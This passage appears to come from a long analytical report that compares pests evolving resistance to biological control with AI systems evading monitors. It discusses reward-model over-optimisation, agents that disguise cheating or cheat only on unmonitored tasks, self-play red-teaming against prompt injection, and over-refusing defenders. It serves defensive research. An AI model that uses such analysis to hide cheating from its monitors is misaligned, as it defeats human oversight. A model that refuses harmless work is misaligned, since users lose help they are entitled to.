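Because the formula squares the gap, resistance builds slowly at first. Widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 3 percentage points to the resistant share, while widening it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds more than 8. A control organism can therefore look secure for some time even though its target is already becoming resistant.

In the model, how much each trait changes per generation depends on how much a small change in the trait improves survival and reproduction, multiplied by the trait's *additive genetic variance*, the part of its variation that parents reliably pass on. Casanovas and colleagues set this variance to zero for a clonal wasp, so the wasp's *p* never changes.

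With the pest's variance at 0.01, a wasp with no variance was parasitising only 5% of pests after 300 generations, compared with 72% for a wasp with more than three times the pest's variance. Some resistance still evolved when the wasp's variance equalled the pest's. Clonal wasps multiply faster because they produce no males, but this did little to help them.

Casanovas and colleagues then ran the model 6,000 times with different settings. On a scale from −1 to 1, resistance had a correlation of 0.73 with the pest's variance and −0.71 with the wasp's. The fitness penalty the pest incurred for resisting mattered little (0.10), and the wasp's penalty for keeping up had no detectable effect. This gives owners of policed AI systems little reason to hope that the burden of evasion will prevent it.

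The model is better at predicting direction than timing. Nobody had measured the variances, so Casanovas and colleagues borrowed values from an older model. The results matched the stem weevil data three years after release, but the real decline was much faster than predicted. The threefold figure comes from the model's equations and assumptions, so it should not become a rule for updating monitors.

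An experiment with aphids casts some doubt on the importance of sexual reproduction itself, and suggests that variation helps only if it includes a trait that works and that trait spreads in time. Käch, Mathé‐Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid evolution of symbiont‐mediated resistance compromises biological control of aphids by parasitoids*, released sexual or clonal wasps into 20 cages of black bean aphids. A third of the aphid strains carried a bacterium that protects them from wasps. The protected aphids took over, the wasps died out in 11 cages, and the sexual wasps did no better than the clonal ones. In the cages where clonal wasps survived to the end, a single type that could overcome the protection had replaced the others, but generally too late to bring the aphids back under control.

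### Adding a second wasp

An obvious response to resistance is to release a second control agent. Casanovas and colleagues simulated this by adding a second wasp after 500 generations. In these runs, the clonal wasps had no variance but attacked at twice the rate, and the sexual wasps had the variance shown in brackets.

| First wasp | Second wasp | Parasitised before | Parasitised by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
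| Clonal | Clonal | 6% | 6% (3% by each) |
| Clonal | Sexual (0.01) | 6% | 50%, all by the sexual wasp |
| Sexual (0.01) | Sexual (0.01) | 40% | 44% (22% by each) |
| Sexual (0.01) | Clonal | 40% | 84%, all by the sexual wasp |

In the model, adding a second clonal wasp achieved nothing, while replacing the clonal wasp with one that could adapt worked far better. The second clonal wasp didn't help because of the model's assumption that the same trait protects the pest from both, so pests that had escaped one were already good at escaping the other. Similarly, a second AI monitor may add nothing if it shares the first one's blind spots.

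In the last row, the clonal wasp died out, yet parasitism surprisingly ended at more than double its earlier level. Casanovas and colleagues explain that the clonal wasp had made the pest evolve faster, which made the sexual wasp change quickly. No field release has confirmed this, and deliberately adding a weak monitor to stimulate a better one would be risky.

### Why resistance to control organisms is rare

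Pests seldom seem to escape like this. In *When is biological-control evolutionarily stable (or is it)*, the ecologists Holt and Hochberg (1997) point out that reports of resistance to chemical pesticides were common, while reports of resistance to predators and parasitic insects were scarce. They accept that people may have looked less often for the second kind, but they also suggest five biological reasons: the pest may lack useful variation, its genetics may stop selection from acting on that variation, selection may be weak, selection may change over time, or the control organism may evolve too.

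They pay most attention to weak selection, which can occur even where control is strong because of the *refuge*, the part of the target population that the control organism does not reach. Suppose a wasp kills 99% of the ordinary pests it reaches, and a new trait doubles a pest's chance of surviving from 1% to 2%. The table shows what happens if the wasp does not reach a tenth of all pests.

| | No refuge | A tenth of pests out of reach |
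|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pests that survive | 1% | 10.9% |
| Pests with the trait that survive | 2% | 11.8% |
| Growth in the ratio of trait to ordinary, per generation | 2 | 1.08 |
| The same if the trait also reduces breeding by 10% | 1.8 | 0.97 |

The wasp still kills 89% of ordinary pests, but most survivors live because of the refuge, so the trait makes little difference to them. If the trait carries even a small disadvantage, it then disappears. Such disadvantages had little effect in the model of Casanovas and colleagues, but this example shows that they can matter when selection is weak.

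California red scale, an insect pest of citrus, may owe its long suppression partly to a refuge. Murdoch and colleagues (2006), in *Biological control*, studied it for 20 years and found a stable balance with the wasp that attacks it. The wasp cannot harm the scale during one stage of the scale's life, and it develops faster than the scale. New Zealand's pastures lack most of these protections. Much of the land is sown with one kind of grass, there are few other natural enemies, and the stem weevil had few places to hide. Goldson, Tomasetto and Popay (2014) had already warned that this combination could turn a spectacular success into a failure.

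Refuges can make a deadlier disease select less strongly for resistance. Resistance to myxomatosis rose more slowly in Britain than in Australia, although fleas spread a very deadly strain in Britain from the beginning. One explanation is that so few infected rabbits survived in Britain that most of those left to breed had never caught the disease, and so had not been selected for resistance.

### Models trained against a fixed scorer

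The closest AI parallel to a clonal wasp is a reward model that stays fixed while developers train another model to score well on it. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then rates new answers. It judges quality more often than misconduct, but like a monitor, it can fail by approving answers it should reject.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" scorer in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive. They trained smaller scorers on the gold scorer's choices, then trained language models to get high marks from the smaller scorers. Those marks kept rising, but the gold scores rose at first and then fell, because the language models had begun to produce answers that the smaller scorers overrated.

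The fall follows a simple curve. Let *d* measure how far training has moved the model from its starting point (technically, the square root of the KL divergence between the two versions' answers). For models trained by reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score is

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *α* and *β* depend on the scorer's size and training data. The gain peaks when log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1 and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, for example:

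| Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, but this did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance. A developer can therefore use such a penalty to stop the model at a shorter distance, but should not expect a higher gold score than an unpenalised model would get at that distance.

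The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and finds that the formula fits these methods too.

More data allows more training before quality falls, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scorers on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a much larger model. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that training may use, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

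√min(log *M*, *K*).

The smaller of log *M* and *K* limits the achievable gain, so the useful amount of training grows with log *M*. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which doubles the useful *K* but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. A developer who keeps training against the same scorer will soon need far more data than anyone can collect. But the theory assumes that people choose the comparisons without knowing which answers are good, and it does not cover a scorer that learns from the model's latest answers during training.

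### Updating the scorer

Several groups have tried updating the scorer along with the model. In 2025 Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi repeatedly trained a model, collected new judgments of its answers and retrained the scorer. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the scorer came closer to the true preferences, but each round brought a smaller gain. Restarting the model from its original version each time was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from over-optimisation they had already learned, even after the scorer was updated.

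Also in 2025, Haitao Hong and colleagues updated a scorer while using it to train a model on mathematics problems. A model trained with a fixed scorer learned to get high marks for wrong answers, and its accuracy collapsed. The model trained with the updated scorer improved slightly more in accuracy than one trained with a simple rule-based checker. The updates worked partly because the checker could reliably confirm many correct answers, which gave the scorer fresh examples to learn from. A monitor that learns only from the misconduct it catches has no such source, so it gets better only at recognising the kinds of misconduct it already catches.

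Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can also teach it to hide misconduct instead of giving it up. An owner who trains a model this way therefore needs another way to find out what it is doing, such as having people review a random sample of its actions in detail.

Biologists have also updated control organisms by breeding them on resistant pests. *Prior adaptation of parasitoids improves biological control of symbiont‐protected pests* describes wasps that became much better at attacking protected aphids after 4 to 10 generations. In one wasp species, the improvement was limited to aphids carrying the strain of protective bacterium that researchers had bred the wasps against. A monitor retrained on last month's evasions may likewise improve only against those kinds of evasion, so its owner should test it on kinds that were not in the training data.

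The model of Casanovas and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the timing of updates matters. Suppose a policed system's trait moves 0.1 further from the monitor's every month, and each update reduces the gap to 0.1. These figures are invented, and real systems won't follow the formula exactly.

| Time between updates | Gap just before an update | Share that evades just before an update |
|---|---|---|
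| 3 months | 0.4 | 15% |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 39% |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 82% |

Lengthening the interval between monitor updates from three months to six more than doubles the highest rate of evasion. The right interval depends on how fast the policed system changes, so a fixed schedule works poorly. A monitor may need no updates for a year if the agents it watches stay the same, but several in a week if its verdicts are used to train them.

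### Deepfake detectors

A detector can become outdated even when hardly anyone is trying to evade it. Deepfake detectors, which look for signs that AI made or altered an image, video or recording, are an example. In 2020 Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a detector on images from one generator and found that it also recognised images from many others, but those generators were fairly similar in design and left similar traces.

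Then diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, became popular. Utkarsh Ojha, Yuheng Li and Yong Jae Lee reported in 2023 that detectors trained on the older kind of generator classed most diffusion images as real, because the detectors relied on the old traces and treated any image without them as genuine. Ojha, Li and Lee got much better results on unfamiliar generators by using features from a model not trained to detect fakes.

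Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated online during 2024 and ran leading open-source detectors on them. On a standard measure of performance, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors, and open-source ones retrained on the new material, did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. These figures date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of detectors on sale today, but they show how quickly a good benchmark score can go out of date.

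Some people alter fakes to get past detectors, but most developers of image generators just want better pictures. When they switch to a new design, it is something like a different pest, and a detector that worked on the old design may not work on the new one. Biologists also have to rule out a different pest before they conclude that resistance has evolved. Tomasetto and colleagues knew of only one other possible case of resistance to an introduced parasitic insect, and new strains of the pest arriving from elsewhere may explain it.

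The remedy depends on why the policed system changes. If it is learning from the monitor's verdicts, the monitor's owner can withhold or delay them. That does not help if the system changes for unrelated reasons. In that case, the owner can run the new version and retrain the monitor on its output before the version goes into use. This is easier for a company that polices its own agents than for a website that receives images from anywhere.

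### Whether AI systems have refuges

A developer could try to create a refuge by leaving some training tasks unmonitored. Suppose a coding agent can earn its reward by cheating but gets nothing if the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 99% of open cheating and 98% of slightly disguised cheating, the same figures as for the wasp. If the monitor covers every task, disguise doubles the expected reward from cheating, from 1% to 2% of the full reward. If a tenth of the tasks are unmonitored, disguise raises it only from 10.9% to 11.8%, and a small drawback, such as extra work that sometimes fails, removes the advantage.

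The unmonitored tasks therefore serve as a refuge, but with a serious drawback, because they also raise the rate at which open cheating is rewarded from 1% to 10.9%. If honest work succeeds half the time, it still earns much more reward than cheating. But if the tasks are so hard that honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, the refuge makes cheating the better strategy. A farmer can tolerate a few surviving pests, but a developer who rewards cheating in about a tenth of cases may end up with a model that cheats whenever it can.

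The agent must also be unable to tell which tasks are monitored. The stem weevil stops feeding when a wasp is near and otherwise eats normally, so it loses feeding time only when evasion is useful. An agent that could recognise the monitored tasks could similarly disguise its cheating on those and cheat openly on the others, and the refuge would then do nothing to discourage disguise. This argument rests on arithmetic, so a developer should test it on a small model before relying on it.

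Keeping one monitor's verdicts entirely out of training avoids most of these problems. All of training then serves as a refuge from that monitor, because evading it brings no reward. Other checks can still remove the incentive to cheat.

The comparison is much looser for outside attackers. Unprotected targets do resemble a refuge, because attackers who can make a living from them have less reason to study a well-defended one. But in a biological refuge, susceptible pests survive and breed with resistant ones, which can keep resistance rare. Attackers don't lose a working method by mixing with people who never needed it. They can store it with almost no effort, and one person who discovers it can pass it to thousands in a day. Easy targets elsewhere may therefore delay the first successful evasion, but they will do little to slow its spread.

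## Train attacking and defending systems against each other

One way to find a monitor's weaknesses before outside attackers do is self-play, in which a red-team agent learns to break a defending model while that model learns to resist. The defender gets a steady supply of attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, and the attacker can't rely on any one method for long. But researchers who evolved competing computer programs found decades ago that this kind of training often stalls, sometimes while its metrics still suggest progress.

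### One round of self-play

OpenAI has described the procedure for its red-team agent in some detail. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, set out a loop with these steps:

1. Choose a task, such as answering a question from a company's files, and one of several defending models to do it.
2. Give the attacker a harmful goal, such as making the defender send private data to a stranger, and one place where it may write, such as a single search result.
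3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, see how it responds and submit a final version.
4. Check that the final version stays within the limits. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and still finished the task.
7. Update both models so that whatever earned a reward becomes more likely.

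The limits keep the training realistic. A real attacker may control one web page but not the search engine or the user's own instructions. Without the check in step 4, the attacker could earn rewards by changing things that no outsider can reach, and the defender would practise against attacks that will never happen. The scoring needs similar care, because Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, so the scoring program recorded violations where a person might see none.

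GPT-Red and its defenders learn at the same time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) freezes one side while the other trains, then swaps them, and *MAGIC* (2026) also alternates between two separate models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both jobs. Its system, Self-RedTeam, writes an attack and then answers it without seeing the reasoning behind the attack. Training this way took 44 to 48% longer than training a defender on a fixed set of attacks, but needed no extra memory.

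### A defender that refuses everything

The easiest way for an AI system to resist attacks is to do nothing. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested one existing defence that let only 3.4% of prompt injections succeed, but the agent it protected completed none of its tasks while under attack. When Liu and colleagues applied another safety method to a Llama model, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

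Self-RedTeam avoids this by starting half of its contests from harmless requests. The attacker rewrites these requests to look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them. Yang and colleagues' CoDeL trains agents to resist prompt injection and scores each step separately for safety and for progress on the user's task.

| What the agent does | Safety | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the injected instruction and advances the task | +2.00 | +1.20 | +3.20 |
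| Refuses the instruction but wastes the step | +2.00 | −2.50 | −0.50 |
| Obeys the instruction while advancing the task | −8.00 | +1.20 | −6.80 |

An agent that refuses an attack and abandons its work therefore scores below zero. When Yang and colleagues removed the progress reward, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely under attack fell from 83% to 49%, and the attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. At least in this system, rewarding usefulness did not weaken the defence.

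### Why best responses can go round in circles

Suppose an attacker can choose among three attacks and a defender among three defences, with these invented attack success rates:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Attack B | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Attack C | 50% | 90% | 10% |

If the attacker starts with A, the defender's best response is defence 1. The attacker then does best by switching to B, and the defender responds with defence 2. The attacker moves to C, the defender moves to defence 3, and the attacker returns to A. The attack success rate jumps between 10% and 90% indefinitely. Each switch improves results against the current opponent, but neither side is better off after a full cycle.

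The defender can stop this by choosing among the three defences at random, each a third of the time. Every attack then succeeds 50% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. If the attacker also picks each attack a third of the time, the defender can't gain by switching either. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. If the defender uses any other mixture, some attack will succeed more than half the time. For example, a defender that used defence 1 half the time and the others a quarter each would let attack B succeed 60% of the time.

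This equilibrium need not be stable, because best responses to a small drift like that one can restart the cycle. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) gives a similar example from nature, the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past the orange-throated ones. Each type becomes common in turn.

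A defender could also escape the cycle by running all three defences at once. Cycling is mainly a danger when the defender can't do this, for example because false alarms must be limited or because the model loses one skill while learning another.

Both sides can find the right mixture by responding to everything the opponent has done so far, not just its latest move. The mathematician George Brown proposed this method, called fictitious play, in 1951. Julia Robinson proved the same year that it leads towards an equilibrium in games like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

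Liu and colleagues argue that self-play could in principle produce a completely safe model if it reaches an equilibrium. They assume that a plain refusal always scores zero and a harmful answer scores less than zero. Suppose that some prompt still got a harmful answer at equilibrium. The attacker would send that prompt every time, so the defender would average less than zero. But the defender could do better by refusing everything and scoring zero, so this would not be an equilibrium.

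The proof is sound, but "harmful" means whatever the scoring model marks as harmful. Liu and colleagues also accept that real training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't establish how safe a model is when training only comes close to one.

### How the training fails

*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists three problems besides cycling. Forgetting occurs when one side loses the ability to beat an opponent it used to beat. Overspecialisation occurs when one side learns to beat some opponents and neglects the rest. Disengagement occurs when the two sides are so unequal that neither learns anything. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), overspecialisation is more likely when success has several parts, and disengagement is more likely when the task favours one side.

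Disengagement follows from the way many current methods learn. The attacker makes several attempts at the same task, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all of them fail, none is above average and the attacker learns nothing from the group. For groups of eight independent attempts, the share that contain both successes and failures is:

| Attacker's success rate | Groups it can learn from |
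|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

A very strong defender therefore makes the attacker useless as a training partner. Giving the attacker partial credit helps. For example, when GPT-Red tries to get forbidden answers, its reward depends on how close the reply came to the worst possible one, so two failed attempts can still score differently. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes an attempt to reward individuals whose opponents got widely varying scores, which failed because such individuals were seldom much of a challenge.

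Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, turned two of these failures into measurements for language models. They sort attacks into 120 kinds, formed from 12 types of harm and 10 styles, and say that an attacker has collapsed when its attacks are concentrated in too few of them. To measure forgetting, they take attacks that succeeded against an earlier defender and compute

forgetting = average of (success rate now − success rate then).

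If a set of old attacks succeeded 40% of the time in round 3 and 55% in round 8, forgetting is 0.15. The two failures reinforce each other, because when an attacker uses only a few kinds of attack, the defender stops training against the others and can forget how to block them.

Yu and colleagues also tested the attacker from *MAGIC* on models it had not trained against. Its success rate was 33% before training, 44% halfway through, and 14% at the end. Against its own training partner, the final attacker succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained one. Someone who saw only the 3.8% would probably credit the defender, though the attacker had also become much worse.

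### Archives and varied opponents

The standard remedy for cycling and forgetting is an archive. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", which keeps past champions so that new competitors have to beat them as well as the latest opponent. They also suggested giving more credit for unusual wins. If nine of ten attackers beat one defender and only one beats another, each win over the first defender earns a ninth of a point and the win over the second earns a whole point. The attacker with the rare skill then survives even if it does badly against other defenders. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) lists this scoring method as a remedy for disengagement.

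Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, recommend testing every attacker against every defender and scoring each on all its contests, so that no system can rank highly by exploiting a single opponent. The method comes from simulated wargames, where contests take little compute. With 50 attackers and 50 defenders, each generation needs 2,500 contests, and with language models each contest requires at least one model call. Raj and Deb expect developers will have to sample opponents or estimate some of the results. They have not yet tried the method on language models.

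*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) tested archives directly, using Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share one memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and altered the programs. Within each round, the search preserved variety by keeping an archive of the best program of each behavioural type, and results got worse when the researchers removed the archive.

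They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones. But a typical evolved program beat or tied only 27.9%, because it had overspecialised on the opponent it was evolved to beat.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 longer contests, in which each new program had to beat earlier champions. The share of 317 human-written programs that the new programs beat or tied rose from round to round. This happened even when newcomers faced only the latest champion, so a changing opponent was enough to make the programs more general. Facing more of the earlier champions had a clearer effect on cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer of these cycles when newcomers faced all the earlier champions instead of only the latest.

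An archive also has a drawback, because a defender that trains equally against every past attack will be slow to respond to a new one. In the tenth round, the newest champion is only one of ten opponents, and each later champion makes up a smaller share.

DACE, the system that Yu and colleagues built, therefore favours old attacks that are probably still dangerous. For each attack it keeps a count of successes *s* and failures *f*, multiplies both by 0.9 at the start of every round, and estimates the danger as

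(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

A new attack enters with one success and an estimate of 0.67. The estimate falls to 0.49 if the defender resists the attack once in the next round, and to 0.38 if it resists once more in the round after. DACE drops an attack only when the estimate is below 0.45 and the two counts add up to more than 2, so it keeps a new attack after one refusal, which may be luck, but drops it after a second in a row. DACE also rewards its attacker for trying neglected kinds of attack. Near the end of training, its attacks covered 88% of the 120 kinds, compared with 46% for *MAGIC*, and succeeded 68% of the time against unfamiliar models. A collection of working attacks like this is dangerous, and Raj and Deb advise developers to restrict access to the attackers they train.

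OpenAI got more varied attacks by using many defenders. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not work on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses instead of repeating the same attack.

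### When one side stops learning

CoDeL offers the clearest comparison, because Yang and colleagues froze each side in turn and measured the attack success rate over ten rounds.

| Who learns | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The defender trained against a frozen attacker finished training with a perfect score, but in the final test attacks succeeded against it 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the defender whose attacker had kept learning. A developer who looked only at the training results would therefore choose the weaker defender. That defender had learned all it could from its fixed set of attacks after about three rounds.

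In their Self-RedTeam experiments, Liu and colleagues found that both attackers and defenders learned more narrowly against a fixed opponent. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% when both sides learned. A defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted them almost perfectly, but it gave harmful answers to 51% of an unfamiliar set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 27% for a model trained by self-play.

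In an experiment with a simple game, systems learned little strategy from opponents that acted at random. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), four defenders had to hold a line against an attacker that sent units towards them. When both sides learned, the attacker shielded one unit behind another in 98% of games and attacked from two sides in 94%. Against random defenders, those figures were only 21% and 14%. Defenders facing a random attacker also learned little teamwork, yet they survived for 216 steps on average, compared with 83 against an attacker that learned, because their opponent was easier. A system would presumably learn more from a competent opponent that was no longer learning than from a random one.

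Lower scores during self-play are no reason to stop it. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), Hemberg, Liu and colleagues trained attackers and defenders on a simulated computer network. When only one side learned, its performance peaked higher and stayed there longer. When both learned, the highs and lows were smaller and the results fluctuated. The experiment was small, with populations of ten and six runs of each kind, but the pattern appeared with every learning method they tried.

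### How far the training carries

Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's training as healthy and stable. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a class of attacks and recovered when the attacker found another. Later attackers also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, which is good evidence against cycling. This stability means that both sides kept learning from each other. To find out how the defender performs against other attackers, a developer needs to test it against ones that took no part in the training.

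OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one of several tests of the trained model, GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios that neither model had been trained on, modelled on a public competition from 2025. The attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, which is a strong result and a lower rate than for any of the earlier models tested. The test left out the other safeguards that surround GPT-5.6 in use, which would probably have lowered the rate further. However, it used the same attacker that had supplied the training attacks.

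OpenAI also ran harder tests, for which it withheld more material from GPT-5.6's training. It trained the model on the weaker half of some of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole sets of tasks out of training, including everything to do with coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. It also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, but they had written those attacks against older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

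The results for CoDeL and DACE also depend on how familiar the attacks are.

| | Attack success rate in a familiar test | Attack success rate in a less familiar test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Under 4%, GPT-Red in new scenarios | 11% to almost 50%, strong attacks and tasks kept out of training |
| CoDeL | 4.2%, the benchmark it trained on | 8.1% and 12.4%, two attackers that adapt to the defence |
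| DACE | 1.6–3.4%, the attacker from the same round | 79.1%, attacks spread over several messages |

The rows are not comparable with each other, and the less familiar tests were often harder in other ways. For example, DACE's 79.1% counts a success if any of ten strategies worked, while single strategies worked 37.5% of the time. Even the 37.5% rate is more than ten times the rate in DACE's training contests, where every attack was a single message. Self-RedTeam's three Qwen models were also vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, which still succeeded between 62% and 80% of the time.

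DACE's defender may also have overspecialised against the attacker it trained with. The fully trained attacker succeeded against it 5.3% of the time, and the untrained attacker 10.3%. Yu and colleagues take the 5.3% as a sign of a strong defence, and they are probably partly right, because the same attacker often broke unfamiliar models. But a defence that was equally strong against all attackers should not have failed more often against an untrained one. The wasps bred on protected aphids had a similar limitation.

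Even a correct success rate can mislead if it counts the wrong thing. In *CHASE* (2026), a red-team agent and a defender went through three cycles of training. The answers the attacker obtained became much less useful for doing harm, with their harmfulness score falling from 0.47 to 0.22, even though the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%. On five kinds of attack kept out of training, the harmfulness score fell from 0.272 after the first cycle to 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third, so each cycle helped less than the one before.

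A defender can also get credit for attacks it didn't stop. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, placed a deliberately minimal defence in front of a language model and ran thirty attacks. The defence got a perfect score without blocking anything, because the model refused all thirty. Their test platform now records what stopped each attack, and it also runs blocked attacks on the model to see whether they would have worked. A developer who does the same can tell a strong defender from a weak attacker, which isn't possible from the success rate alone.

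Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or several messages, so a model trained on its attacks is more likely to have gaps there. New kinds of attack also keep appearing. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that by September GPT-Red had found injected instructions that spread from one simulated agent to another. GPT-5.6 was already in use by then, but OpenAI had planned for new attacks by continuing its automated tests after release.

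## Deploy automated defenders against attackers who also adapt

The owner of an automated defender on a live system controls only the defender, whereas a developer running self-play controls both sides. The attackers may be using equally capable AI to look for the same weaknesses. The best-documented contest of this kind is over flaws in ordinary software. AI agents and their monitors also run on such software, so a flaw in it can make an otherwise good policing system fail.

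### From flaw to installed repair

An automated defender first searches for flaws. It may feed a program millions of odd inputs until one makes it crash, a method called fuzzing, or have a language model read the code and flag suspicious passages. It then confirms a suspected flaw by building an input that reliably triggers it. After rewriting the faulty code, it can rerun that input to check that the flaw is gone, and run the program's usual tests to check that nothing else has broken. The program's maintainers then have to accept the repair and publish a new version, and users have to install it.

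DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to find out how much of this work machines could do alone. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, describes the task as building fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws in real programs written in C and Java. For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes per repair on average and spending about $152 per successful task.

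The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C. All these figures combine the results of seven teams, so a single system would probably have done worse. However, models have become much better at finding flaws since 2025. The winning system and its rivals are open source (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025), so attackers can use them too.

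The contest used automatic scoring to determine whether a repair counted, so it left out the last step, in which a maintainer reads the repair and users install it.

### Glasswing and the wait for people

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, does include that step. Anthropic gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. It also searches open-source programs itself and reports any flaws to their maintainers. Anthropic publishes running totals for its own searches on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

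| Stage | Flaws by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Six security firms check the findings by reproducing each one and writing a report. Anthropic calls this human review the slowest step. The firms had examined about a sixth of the possible flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, which saves time but leaves the maintainers to identify false alarms. Maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the reported flaws, though this share should rise because some of the reports were recent.

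VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. The security company found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger that accompanies the dashboard, 15 more than in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard listed 421 repairs and the ledger 202. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the dashboard or the ledger is closer to the truth, but both counts are small compared with the number of flaws found. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither count includes the repairs Glasswing's partners make to their own products, which may be numerous. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put over five times as many repairs as usual into its latest release.

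VulnCheck also criticises the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them is better evidence for VulnCheck's point.

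The quality of the findings also matters, because maintainers' time is limited. The security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real flaws that maintainers already knew about or saw no reason to fix. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received findings from a newer Anthropic service that skips human review. Of 34 published reports, Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet judged nine. This is a small sample from one project, but a maintainer who gets several such reports a day will probably start to skim them, as clinicians do with drug alerts.

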